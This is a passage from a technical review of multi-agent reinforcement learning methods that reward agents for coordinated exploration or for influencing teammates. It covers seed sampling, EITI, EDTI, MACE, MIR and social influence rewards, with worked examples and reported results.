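Agents can also spread out without a diversity reward if they interpret the same data differently. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that learn in parallel and share every observation immediately. They argue that efficient exploration has three requirements:

- Adaptivity means that agents use new information as soon as any of them finds it.
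- Commitment means that an agent carries through a sequence of actions long enough to learn something from it.
- Diversity means that agents investigate different possibilities.

Seed sampling gives each agent a fixed seed at the start, made of one or more random numbers. At every step, the agent combines its seed with the group's current beliefs to form a guess about the environment, then acts as if the guess were true. For a single uncertain reward with a bell-shaped belief, agent k's guess is μ + σz_k, where μ is the group's estimate of the reward, σ is the group's uncertainty and z_k is the agent's seed.

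Suppose the group believes that a distant reward is worth 0, give or take 10. An agent with a seed of 1.2 guesses 12 and sets off to find it, while one with a seed of −0.5 guesses −5 and looks elsewhere. The first agent keeps going because its seed stays the same. If shared data later change the belief to 3, give or take 1, the guesses become 4.2 and 2.5, and the agents largely agree.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy compared this with two alternatives. In one, called Thompson resampling, each agent makes a new random guess at every step, so it lacks commitment. In a chain of 100 positions with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other, it keeps changing direction. After 150 random steps it is typically about 12 positions from the start, though each end is about 50 positions away. Adding more agents did not improve the average result.

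The other alternative, concurrent UCRL, makes every agent act on the same optimistic estimate, so the agents lack diversity. Given ten chains to explore, they all head for the most uncertain one. Concurrent UCRL needed 100,000 agents to match seed sampling's average performance with 100. On a harder problem, finding the best ten-step path through a random network, concurrent UCRL lost 49.9% more total reward than seed sampling, and resampling lost 191% more than seed sampling.

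*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended seed sampling to neural networks. Each agent adds its own fixed noise to the shared data before training, so agents learn different values from the same observations. The paper also tested the original version on swinging up and balancing a pole. Seed sampling improved quickly as the number of agents grew, while three methods that each lacked one of the requirements improved much more slowly or not at all.

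### What these theories leave out

Mixture entropy assumes that all agents have the same state space. Zamboni and colleagues note that designers can pad the agents' states to make them match, but the score still treats the agents as interchangeable. If only one of two robots can lift a box, the other robot's visits to it also count as coverage.

Parallel-agent entropy and seed sampling also assume that agents do not affect one another's surroundings. For example, an agent in one copy of a maze cannot hold a door open for an agent in another copy. These results therefore cover how agents can divide a search, but not how they can help one another explore.

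Good coverage also does not ensure that agents meet. Suppose the team earns its reward only when both agents are in the same room. Agents that roam the four rooms independently are together a quarter of the time, but agents that split the rooms between them never meet, even though their mixture score is perfect. The roaming pair has higher long-run joint entropy, but maximising it means trying every combination of positions, including many that are useless for the task.

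## Door-and-switch experiments: rewarding an agent for what it opens up to a teammate

An agent that holds a door open covers no new ground, so a reward for coverage does little to keep it there. Wang and colleagues built the door-and-switch puzzle to test rewards that would encourage this kind of help. Each agent receives the team reward plus an ordinary curiosity bonus, which shrinks with the square root of its visits to a place. They then test two versions of an added term that rewards how much one agent affects another.

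### Changing where a teammate goes

Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) compares two predictions of where B will be on the next step. One uses the positions and actions of both agents, and the other uses only B's. Agent A receives

r_A = r_team + u_A + β · ln [ p(s_B′ | s_A, s_B, a_A, a_B) / p(s_B′ | s_B, a_B) ]

Here s is an agent's position, a is its action, s_B′ is B's next position and u_A is A's own novelty bonus. If A has no effect on B's next position, the two predictions are equal, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

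Suppose B stands at the door and tries to walk through. Early in training, A is on the switch for one in ten of these attempts. The probability that B gets through is therefore 0.1 if we know nothing about A, and 1 if we know A is on the switch. When B walks through, A receives the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, ln 10, or about 2.3. Once A is on the switch for half of B's attempts, the reward falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

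Averaged over everything the agents do, the log term equals the mutual information between B's next position and A's position and action, given B's own position and action. Increasing this average is complicated because A's policy affects both how often each situation occurs and the ratio inside the log. Wang and colleagues show that the policy's effect through the ratio averages to zero, since the probabilities of B's possible next positions always add to 1. What remains has the form of ordinary policy learning, so A can treat the log term as a reward at each step.

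The probabilities can come from counting which moves led where. In the basic puzzle, this required a table of 100 million entries, which took 1.6 GB of memory per agent. Replacing the table with a neural network of about 75,000 parameters cut this to 0.6 MB, though learning took slightly longer.

EITI measures how much A changes B's movements, regardless of whether the change helps. If A leaves the switch and the door shuts, B stays where it is because of A, so this also counts as influence. When A is on the switch for half of B's attempts, A receives the same reward, ln 2, for holding the door open as for letting it shut.

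### Changing it for the better

The other version, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), measures what A's behaviour is worth to B. It calculates the value of interaction, which is the difference between two estimates of B's expected reward. The first estimate uses A's actual position and action. The second is a counterfactual that averages over A's possible positions and actions, weighted by how often each combination occurs when B is in the same position and takes the same action. Both estimates include B's future novelty bonuses as well as the team reward.

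Wang and colleagues rewrite this difference in terms of what actually happened. If A's behaviour made B's next position more likely, the counterfactual gives that position less weight, by the factor

q = p(s_B′ | s_B, a_B) / p(s_B′ | s_A, s_B, a_A, a_B)

This is EITI's ratio turned upside down. The value of interaction is then the average of

r_B − r̄_B + γ · (1 − q) · V_B(s′)

where r_B is B's immediate reward, r̄_B is its average over A's possible behaviour, and V_B(s′) is the reward B can expect from the next state onwards. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

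To obtain a reward for A, Wang and colleagues drop r̄_B because, by their proof, it does not affect what A learns. That proof treats the places B visits as unaffected by A's policy, which is only an approximation in a puzzle about doors. The team reward is already part of what A receives, so the extra reward is β times

u_B + γ · (1 − q) · V_B(s′)

The table compares the two versions at the door, assuming B can expect a reward of 10 from the new room and 1 from the old one, and leaving out discounting and B's immediate novelty u_B.

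| Share of B's attempts with A on the switch | EITI, A on the switch | EITI, A elsewhere | EDTI, A on the switch | EDTI, A elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.9 |

With EITI, an agent that nearly always holds the door gets the largest reward when it leaves. Mutual information is highest when A's behaviour is hardest to predict, so if EITI were its only reward, A would spend half its time on the switch. EDTI favours holding the door in all three rows, but the margin shrinks from each row to the next.

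EDTI depends on a good estimate of V_B, which the agents don't have at first. In the basic puzzle, the EITI reward picked out the switches and the door within 100 policy updates, while the EDTI reward took about 2,100.

### Results and a rerun

Wang and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and plotted results on the basic puzzle over 9,000 updates. Agents with EITI or EDTI learned to get both members of the team into the right room, which earns a reward of 1,000. Agents rewarded only for their own novelty did not learn this, and neither did agents with an earlier reward by Jaques and colleagues, which measures influence on a teammate's choices rather than on where the teammate can go.

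Three other methods also solved the puzzle, but more slowly. One was a novelty reward by Iqbal and Sha, and another was a single central controller rewarded for new combinations of positions. In the third, A received B's immediate novelty reward on top of its own.

A harder maze tested whether EDTI could distinguish useful from useless influence. The maze has a large room and three small ones, only one of which earns the team reward. Standing on the switch in the large room opens the doors to all three small rooms. After 7,400 updates, the EITI reward was still about the same at every door. The EDTI reward was noisy at first, but as novelty wore off it concentrated on the door to the rewarded room, and EDTI agents did better than EITI agents.

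The remaining tasks have no doors. In one, two agents must push a heavy box to the wall, and it moves only if both push in the same direction at once. An agent that pushes alone stays where it is, so each agent's movement at the box depends on the other's. Agents trained with either influence reward learned to solve the task, while those trained with the other methods earned little or no reward.

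In another task, two agents on an island can collect nine treasures worth 10 each or hunt a beast worth 300. The beast has eight units of energy and each agent has five, so an agent that attacks alone loses. Collecting treasure is easier to learn, and it draws the agents apart. Influence rewards encouraged them to approach the beast together, since an agent loses health more slowly when the beast has two targets. A larger version with four agents gave similar results. Overall, EITI did better than EDTI when every kind of influence helped with the task, and worse when some kinds did not.

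Liu and colleagues reran both methods with the released code and measured training in environment steps instead of policy updates. After 3 million steps, neither had solved the basic puzzle, the four-room maze or the box task. The table shows how many steps each method needed to succeed 80% of the time. CMAE is Liu and colleagues' own method.

| Task | EITI | EDTI | CMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door and switch | 384 million | 381 million | 2.4 million |
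| Four rooms | 448 million | 382 million | 2.4 million |
| Heavy box | 307 million | 160 million | 2.3 million |

Part of the gap comes from the learning algorithm. The released code collects 16,384 steps before every update, while CMAE reuses old experience and stores its values in a table. Shorter batches did not help. After more than 500 million steps in the four-room maze, success rates were 55% for EITI and 60% for EDTI with batches half as long, and zero with batches a quarter as long. At 16,384 steps per update, the 9,000 updates in the original plots come to about 147 million steps, which is already a lot for two agents on a grid of 900 cells.

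CMAE also succeeds without any reward for influence. It considers a few variables at a time, such as one agent's position and whether the door is open, and picks a combination that has rarely occurred as a shared goal. Both agents receive a bonus for reaching it. The approach suits these tasks because the reward depends on few variables. The box can be in 225 places, whereas the box and both agents together have more than 11 million possible arrangements. EITI and EDTI can solve the puzzle by rewarding influence, but CMAE's success shows that this isn't the only way, and it probably isn't the most efficient.

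### One number per step

EITI and EDTI need every agent's position and action during training. Jiang and colleagues wanted agents to learn separately, so their method, MACE, lets each agent send its teammates only one number per step, the novelty of its latest observation. Agent i's training then works as follows:

1. At each step t, agent i adds up everyone's novelty, its own included, and receives the total as a reward.
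2. At the end of the episode, it works out how much novelty each teammate j went on to find after step t. This is z_j, a discounted sum of the numbers that j sent.
3. From its records, it estimates p(a_i | o_i, z_j), the probability that it had taken action a_i, given what it saw at the time and what j later found.
4. It compares this with π(a_i | o_i), the probability that its policy gave the action in the first place.

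The full reward is

r_i = r_team + Σ_j u_j + λ · Σ_{j≠i} z_j · ln [ p(a_i | o_i, z_j) / π(a_i | o_i) ]

where λ sets the weight of the last term. Jiang and colleagues call that term the hindsight reward, because the agent can calculate it only once it knows what its teammates found. If the action had nothing to do with the teammate's discoveries, knowing z_j does not change its probability, and the logarithm is zero.

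Without the factor z_j, the hindsight reward would average out to ordinary mutual information between i's action and j's later novelty. Jiang and colleagues show with an example why they prefer a weighted version. In each of two states, agent i can take action 1 or 2, and its teammate then finds novelty worth 1, 5 or 9 with these probabilities:

| State and action | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
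| State 1, action 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| State 2, action 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| State 2, action 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent takes both actions equally often. In state 1, the overall probabilities of 1, 5 and 9 are then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. For action 1, the sum is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.46 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.31. The other action gives the same total, and so do both actions in state 2. The mutual information is the average over the two actions, so it is about 0.31 nats in both states (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

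Yet the choice matters more in state 2, where it decides whether the teammate probably finds novelty of 9 or 5, than in state 1, where it decides between 5 and 1. Weighted mutual information multiplies each term by the novelty found. In state 1, action 1 then gives 5 × 0.46 − 1 × 0.15 = 2.15 and action 2 gives 1 × 0.46 − 5 × 0.15 = −0.29, for an average of 0.93. In state 2, the actions give 0.95 and 3.39, for an average of 2.17. Unlike plain mutual information, the weighted version makes state 2 more attractive and, within each state, favours the action that helps the teammate more.

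Novelty keeps falling during training, so a value of z_j that was high early on would be impossible later. In the mazes, Jiang and colleagues therefore rank the novelty scores in each batch, divide them into five equal groups and replace each score with its group's fixed value, from 0.1 to 0.9, before estimating the probabilities.

They tested MACE in the three mazes that agents had failed to solve when rewarded only for their own novelty: the basic puzzle, a maze with three small rooms and a maze for three agents. The three-agent maze requires a chain of four steps, and in each step one agent must hold a switch while another goes through a door. Adding the hindsight reward to an agent's own novelty improved results, as did replacing its own novelty with the team's total. MACE, which combines the team's total with the hindsight reward, did best in all three.

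Maps of the rewards in the basic puzzle suggest why. The total novelty was higher across the lower part of the left room, where the switch is, because A kept receiving B's novelty after B went through the door, while the hindsight reward was concentrated around the switch.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the hindsight reward. One removed the factor z_j, leaving plain mutual information, and the other removed the logarithm, so that agent i received z_j whatever it had done. Both did worse than MACE in all three mazes. Making the weight λ ten times larger or smaller also gave clearly worse results, which fits Son and colleagues' complaint that added rewards of this kind need careful tuning.

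In the kitchen game Overcooked, MACE again did better than versions that used only part of its reward, over eight runs in each of three kitchens. But there, total novelty alone did better than own novelty plus the hindsight reward, especially when the cooks could pass items only across the middle of the counter. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in more complicated tasks, knowing that a teammate has found something new may matter more than knowing who made it possible.

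### Mutual intrinsic reward

Chen and colleagues leave out the question of who made it possible. Their mutual intrinsic reward, or MIR, is an addition to existing single-agent methods, and they tried it with two. NovelD rewards an agent when novelty rises from one step to the next, as it does at the edge of explored territory. Its reward is

max(novelty now − α · novelty before, 0)

where α sets how much of the previous step's novelty to subtract. DEIR trains a network to recognise whether two observations came directly after each other, then uses what the network has learned to measure how different a new observation is from earlier ones in the same episode.

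With MIR, each agent still receives this reward for its own observations, r_i,own. It also receives m_i, the highest result from a similar calculation on each teammate's observations, so two teammates in the same new room count only once. MIR needs no extra network because the teammates' networks already produce the scores.

To discourage free-riding, Chen and colleagues multiply m_i by a share that depends on the agent's own discoveries:

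w_i = exp(r_i,own / T) / Σ_k exp(r_k,own / T)

This formula, called a softmax, gives larger shares to agents whose own rewards are higher, and the shares add up to 1. The temperature T sets how unequal the shares are.

For their tests, Chen and colleagues turned MiniGrid, a popular set of single-agent mazes, into a multi-agent version called MiniGrid-MA. Its mazes measure 6 to 16 cells on a side, contain keys or switches, and have two or three agents. The score is the team reward described in the first section, which is between 1 and 2 for a success and zero otherwise. An average of 0.5 means the team succeeded in a quarter to a half of its episodes.

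The comparison covers 15 map settings. Added to NovelD, MIR raised the score in 10, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Added to DEIR, it raised 14 and lowered one. Some examples:

| Map | Agents | NovelD | NovelD + MIR | DEIR | DEIR + MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKeyB, 6 × 6 | 2 | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| DoorSwitch, 8 × 8 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| DoorSwitch, 16 × 16 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
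| DoorSwitchC, 8 × 8 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| DoorSwitchD, 14 × 14 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All four of NovelD's losses came on maps with sides of 8 or 10 cells, where it already did fairly well alone. Its largest gains in the switch mazes came on bigger maps. This may be because two agents in a small maze can find the solution by chance while following their own curiosity, so a reward for a teammate's novelty mostly interferes. The three-agent mazes remained very hard, and no method scored above 0.11 in those with sides of 12 cells or more.

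These scores are the highest average rewards that each method reached, and the table gives no error bars. Taking the highest value favors methods whose results vary a lot, and a difference such as 1.27 against 1.22 could easily be chance. The number of wins is more informative. If MIR made no difference and each map were a coin toss, it would win at least 10 of the 14 untied comparisons with NovelD about 9% of the time, and at least 14 of the 15 with DEIR about 0.05% of the time. The evidence that MIR helps DEIR is much stronger than the evidence that it helps NovelD.

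Chen and colleagues also ran MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method, with no intrinsic reward. In the smallest maze it scored 0.80, while random network distillation scored 0.24. A badly suited intrinsic reward can therefore be worse than none, even in a maze with sparse rewards.

### Does the agent have to be the cause?

Unlike MIR, EDTI and MACE try to reward A only for its own contribution. This distinction matters little in the first section's door example. The agents' total novelty is 1.01 if A stays on the switch and 0.02 if it leaves, so A gains 0.99 by staying, the same as its influence reward. An agent learns from the difference between its options, so a reward it receives either way does not change which option is better.

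Unearned rewards make credit assignment harder because B's luck elsewhere in the maze obscures the effect of the switch. Wang and colleagues say they subtract a counterfactual because of this noise.

The experiments fit this account. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rewarding A for B's immediate novelty was enough to solve the basic puzzle. In Jiang and colleagues' mazes, rewarding total novelty worked better than rewarding each agent's own novelty. Both methods did worse than the ones that tried to isolate A's contribution.

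Rewarding A for everything B will find in future worked poorly in both studies. Wang and colleagues added B's immediate novelty and its expected future reward to A's reward at each step, and the agents failed to solve the puzzle. Jiang and colleagues tried a version without the logarithm, giving A z_j at each step, and the results were worse than MACE's.

One likely reason is that A's reward counts late discoveries more times than early ones. Without discounting, a discovery that B makes at step 100 is part of A's reward at each of the 100 steps up to that point, while a discovery at step 10 counts only ten times. Late events therefore dominate A's reward, and most of them have little to do with what A did. The counterfactual in EDTI and the logarithm in MACE remove most of this effect, because both are zero when A's action made no difference.

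MIR rewards a teammate's novelty only when it occurs, so it resembles the versions that worked. The poor result for z_j is therefore weak evidence against MIR. Chen and colleagues compared MIR only with rewards for an agent's own novelty, so we can't tell from their scores whether a counterfactual would have done better.

The mixing step in MIR is harder to defend, because an agent can receive less when its help leads to a larger discovery. Suppose that T is 1, that A waits on the switch and sees nothing new, and that B receives a reward of 1 for entering the new room. A's share is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, so A receives 0.27. If B's discovery is worth 3, A's share falls to 0.05 and its reward to 0.14. B gains nothing from its larger share, because A has found nothing for B to be rewarded for.

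Chen and colleagues normalise their rewards, which may keep the gap between agents small, but a lower temperature would widen it. The mixing protects against free-riding by treating an agent with nothing new to see as idle, but in a door puzzle that agent may be doing the most important job. The published comparison does not include MIR without the mixing, so how much the mixing harms performance is unknown.

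Measuring causation also requires suitable data, not just a suitable formula. When an agent chooses its action at random, given what it currently sees, each choice is like a small randomised trial, so any link between the action and what happens next must come from the action. This no longer holds when the data come from several policies. Suppose both agents moved left often early in training, when everything was new. In the pooled data, moving left would be associated with high novelty for the teammate, even though it caused none of it.

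MACE has some of this error because it pools data from the ten most recent training rounds. In two of the three mazes, this worked better than using only the latest round, which gave too little data. Ten rounds also worked better than 50 in two mazes.

In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) address this problem by intervening on the agent's action. They train a model to predict a teammate's next state from the agent's current state and action. They then calculate the mutual information between the action and that next state as if the agent chose all its actions with equal probability, regardless of its actual policy.

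This would stop the reward from fading in the door task. Suppose A stands next to the switch, one of its four moves takes it onto the switch, and the door responds at once while B is trying to get through. If the calculation treats all four moves as equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.56 nats, and it stays there even after A has learned to make the right move every time.

However, the reward no longer depends on which action A takes. Du and colleagues reward an agent for being in a situation where it could affect a teammate, so A would receive the same 0.56 for stepping onto the switch as for walking away from it. Some other reward must teach A which to do. The influence also doesn't have to help the teammate. Their example of strong influence is a robot close to another and in line with its path, where it could just as well be an obstacle.

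Du and colleagues tested the method with particles that chase prey, spread out to landmarks or form a line, in teams of three to five. It generally did better than the same learner without the bonus and better than two rewards based on correlated behaviour, although the advantage was small with four predators. With five predators, they also tried taking the actions from stored experience instead of intervening, and the results were significantly worse. This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that an influence reward benefits from measuring causation properly, but it comes from a single prey-chasing task, which is quite different from holding a door open.

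Causal estimates can also identify agents that contribute nothing. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) estimate whether an agent's observations have a causal link to the team reward, and penalise the agent if they do not. They report that this makes "lazy agents" behave more intelligently. But the estimate requires a team reward, so the method can improve a team that sometimes succeeds but offers little to one that has never got through the door.

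### Puzzles with a known answer

The main advantage of a switch maze is that researchers know where the critical states are. Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues could each map their reward and check that it was highest near a switch. In a football match or a warehouse, nobody could say in advance where the reward should be highest, and a better score might have another cause.

The same simplicity limits what we can learn from the mazes. Most influence in them is helpful, because opening a door never hurts anyone and at worst the door leads to a useless room. An agent that seeks influence for its own sake will therefore look like a good teammate. Positions on a grid are also easy to count, which helps methods that must estimate how likely each move was.

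*Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) presents puzzles in which mistakes have worse consequences. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it steps into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns 1, a death subtracts 1 and ends the episode, and blocking a beam earns nothing. Standard team-learning methods could not complete the task, and curiosity based on random network distillation was not enough to get the agents past the beams.

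Molinghen and colleagues suspect that the main cause is that crossing a beam earns no reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) points out that they gave no evidence for this. An influence reward would test the idea directly by rewarding that step.

An agent can also learn to help without any measure of novelty. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) describes a door puzzle in which only one agent, the leader, can collect an apple. The leader trains first, alongside a partner that moves at random, and then stops learning. The partner then trains on a reward for how much choice the leader will have in future, which is greater in open areas than in confined ones. The experiment measured this choice over different numbers of future steps, from one to 12. With only one step, an open door affects the reward only when the leader is right beside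 it.

This reward would not fade as the rooms become familiar, because an open door gives the leader more choice no matter how often the leader has gone through it. The reward suits a helper whose only job is to assist, but agents in the switch mazes must take turns helping and exploring.

It is still unclear how much such rewards hurt performance when agents don't need help. Chen and colleagues expect that MIR may make standard methods perform worse on some hard tasks that don't require cooperation. Every map in MiniGrid-MA requires cooperation, so scores on those maps can't be used to measure this effect.

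## Messaging experiments: rewarding agents for influencing one another's choices

The rewards in the door puzzles depend on where a teammate can go and what it can find there. An older approach rewards an agent for changing a teammate's decisions. This suits teams whose members help one another mainly by sharing information, for example when one agent can see something another cannot.

### The social influence reward

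Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the basic version, agent k acts first, and agent j sees k's action before choosing its own. The training program then works out how likely j would have been to choose each of its actions if k had acted differently. It averages these probabilities over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do it. The result, p(a_j | s_j), describes how j would act on average if it did not know k's action. The influence reward is the KL divergence between j's actual probabilities and this average, added up over teammates:

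c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

Here s_j is what j observes. Agent k learns from a weighted sum of c_k and its ordinary reward.

As an example, let k either move or stand still, while j, which is cleaning a river, either leaves to look for apples or carries on cleaning. If k moves, j leaves with probability 0.9. If k stands still, j leaves with probability 0.1. When k moves half the time, j's average probability of leaving is 0.5, and moving earns k

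0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

k earns the same for standing still. If k moves only a tenth of the time, j's average drops to 0.18. k then earns 1.24 for moving and 0.025 for standing still, an average of about 0.15. k therefore earns a lot each time it sends a rare signal, but it does best overall by varying its behaviour. Averaged over k's actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' choices.

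As long as j kept responding, agent k would earn 0.37 for moving at random, just as it would for moving whenever apples appear, because the formula does not require k's movements to carry information. But j learns from its own reward, so it has no reason to keep responding to random movements.

The formula also gives no reward for help that leaves a teammate's decision unchanged. In the door puzzle, B may walk towards the door whether or not A is on the switch. A's step onto the switch then changes where B ends up but not what B chose, which may partly explain why this reward failed in Wang and colleagues' tests.

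### Apples and rivers

Jaques and colleagues used two games with five agents, in which each agent earns 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy agents destroy the supply. Neither game has a team reward. An agent earns the most by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that share all rewards.

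The table shows the total reward of all five agents at the end of training.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, so agents must be able to see one another's rewards. In the last version in the table, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions and uses these predictions to calculate its own influence. It no longer needs access to their policies, but it is rewarded only for influencing teammates it can see, because its predictions about those it cannot see are less reliable.

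All three influence versions beat standard learning in both games. Part of the gain could have come from the influence agents' extra information or network parts, so Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with the same additions but no influence reward. The influence agents still did better. It is less clear which version works best, because the one that models other agents came first in Cleanup but last of the three in Harvest. The scores come from five seeds run with the best settings found in a random search. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the others can harvest sustainably more easily with one fewer competitor.

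In a recording of one high-scoring Cleanup run with a single influencer, the other agents wandered while waiting for apples, but the influencer moved only when it was going after one. Its movement therefore signaled to teammates who could not see the apples that some had grown. When the influencer turned away from the apple patch, an agent cleaning the river could tell that none had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in Harvest.

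In Cleanup, the best settings for influence through actions also rewarded the agents that responded to the influencer. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) bases its reward on this idea, crediting agents both for influencing others and for being open to influence.

In a simpler test that resembles the door puzzle, one agent starts in a closed box, and the other can open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Agents without the influence reward never learned to open the box, while those with it did so in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

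Jaques and colleagues came closest to a team reward when they trained agents on their own reward plus 0.85 times everyone else's. Together, these agents collected more apples than selfish ones. But in every Cleanup solution with a total reward above 20, at least one agent's own reward was zero or less. In a team that shares its reward, this is a division of labour rather than exploitation, as it would be among selfish agents.

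### Messages that a listener can ignore

Influence through actions can be harmful, since blocking a teammate's path also changes its behaviour. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid this problem. In their second experiment, each agent sends one symbol per step, which the others receive on the next step. Each agent has a message policy, which receives the influence reward, and a separate acting policy, which is rewarded only for collecting apples. A listener should therefore respond to a message only if doing so helps it collect more apples.

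The results fit this argument. In Cleanup, the best settings gave the message policy no reward for apples. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and the listener's next action clearly depended on the symbol only in those steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that responded more to messages earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, an agent that has simply learned better might both respond more to messages and collect more apples. Jaques and colleagues add that because the agents meet repeatedly, a speaker that misled its listeners would lose its influence. This may not hold when agents meet only once.

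The argument also assumes that another agent already responds to messages. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tested the influence reward on two tasks with a team reward and found that it did not help in either. In the first task, a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and both agents receive 1 if the listener gives the correct sum. Without communication, the listener has to guess the speaker's digit and is right about one time in ten. None of the 50 runs with the influence reward had an average team reward above 0.2.

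Eccles and colleagues give a plausible reason. For any given listener, the most influential messages don't depend on the digit the speaker sees. The reward therefore gives the speaker no reason to send different symbols for different digits, so the listener can't learn anything about the digit from the messages. Two other additions to training worked much better. One encouraged the speaker to send different messages in different situations, and the agents learned to communicate in 98% of runs. The other encouraged the listener to act differently after different messages, and the agents learned to communicate in 88% of runs. With both additions, every run succeeded.

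In the second task, one agent can easily find treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search several tunnels. Useful communication developed in 28% of runs with neither of Eccles and colleagues' additions and in 94% with both, but rewarding the speaker for influence brought no significant improvement. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) showed that agents can send informative messages that no teammate acts on, so it makes sense to target both the speaker and the listener.

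When agents share a reward, these failures matter more than the successes in Cleanup, although the two sets of experiments also differ in team size and learning method. Even in Cleanup and Harvest, the benefit may depend on the details of training. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) used a different learning algorithm, without tuning, to test curiosity combined with a reward for influence-like control in both games, and found no conclusive effect.

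Some later rewards also depend on whether the influence was useful. *MAGIC* (2026) adjusts an agent's reward for affecting its teammates according to how well the team does at the task. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards language-model agents for messages that move listeners towards the correct option.

### Paying a teammate directly

An influence reward goes to the agent that does the influencing. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), self-interested agents instead reward one another. The recipients learn from these rewards and then play another episode. Each giver compares its own task reward in that episode with the amount it gave away, and adjusts its giving. In a two-player test, one agent must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn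 10. Over 20 runs, the agents came close to the best possible total of 9, whereas standard learners never found the solution. Adding an ordinary "give reward" action worked only in some runs, because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Unlike an influence reward, such gifts compensate the agent that does the unrewarding job. If both agents shared the apples, the cleaner would need no compensation, although the agents would still have to discover that cleaning increases their reward.

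### Combining influence with novelty

Kölle and colleagues designed PIMAEX to reward agents for messages that lead teammates to unfamiliar situations. Agent j's reward is a sum over its teammates k:

r_j = Σ_{k≠j} [ α · PI_{j→k} + β · PI_{j→k} · r_k + γ · VI_{j→k} ]

The coefficients α, β and γ weight the three terms. Here, β is not the exploration weight from earlier sections, and γ is not a discount factor.

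- The α term rewards policy influence, PI, which is j's effect on k's choices. It is essentially the social influence reward.
- The β term multiplies that influence by r_k, a weighted sum of k's task reward and k's novelty reward. This term was new.
- The γ term rewards value influence, VI, which is how much j's message raises k's estimate of its own future reward. It is similar to the value of interaction in the door experiments.

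Agents exchange symbols, as in Jaques and colleagues' message experiment. The program measures both kinds of influence by comparing the effect of the symbol agent j sent with the average effect of the other symbols j could have sent.

Kölle and colleagues tried two measures of policy influence, the KL divergence that Jaques and colleagues used and pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information is calculated only for the action agent k took. It is the logarithm of the ratio between that action's probability given the real message and its average probability given the alternative messages, so it is negative if the real message made the action less likely.

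The α and β terms can favour quite different messages. Suppose a teammate would explore with probability 0.2 on average and otherwise consume, and that it gets novelty of 0.5 from exploring and 0.1 from consuming. One message raises its probability of exploring to 0.6, and another lowers it to zero. The table shows j's expected reward for each message, with the term's weight set to 1.

| Message | α term | β term |
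|---|---|---|
| Raises exploring to 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Lowers exploring to 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The α term gives j a substantial reward for talking a teammate out of exploring. The β term gives it almost nothing for that.

### The Consume/Explore task

Kölle and colleagues tested PIMAEX on a task they designed themselves. Each of four agents has a production line that delivers C items every ten steps to a store with room for ten. At each step, an agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, explore, or do nothing. Exploring earns no immediate reward, but every 2,000 successful attempts raise C by one for all four agents, from 1 up to a maximum of 5. An attempt is certain to succeed if at least two agents explore at once, but an agent exploring alone succeeds only by chance.

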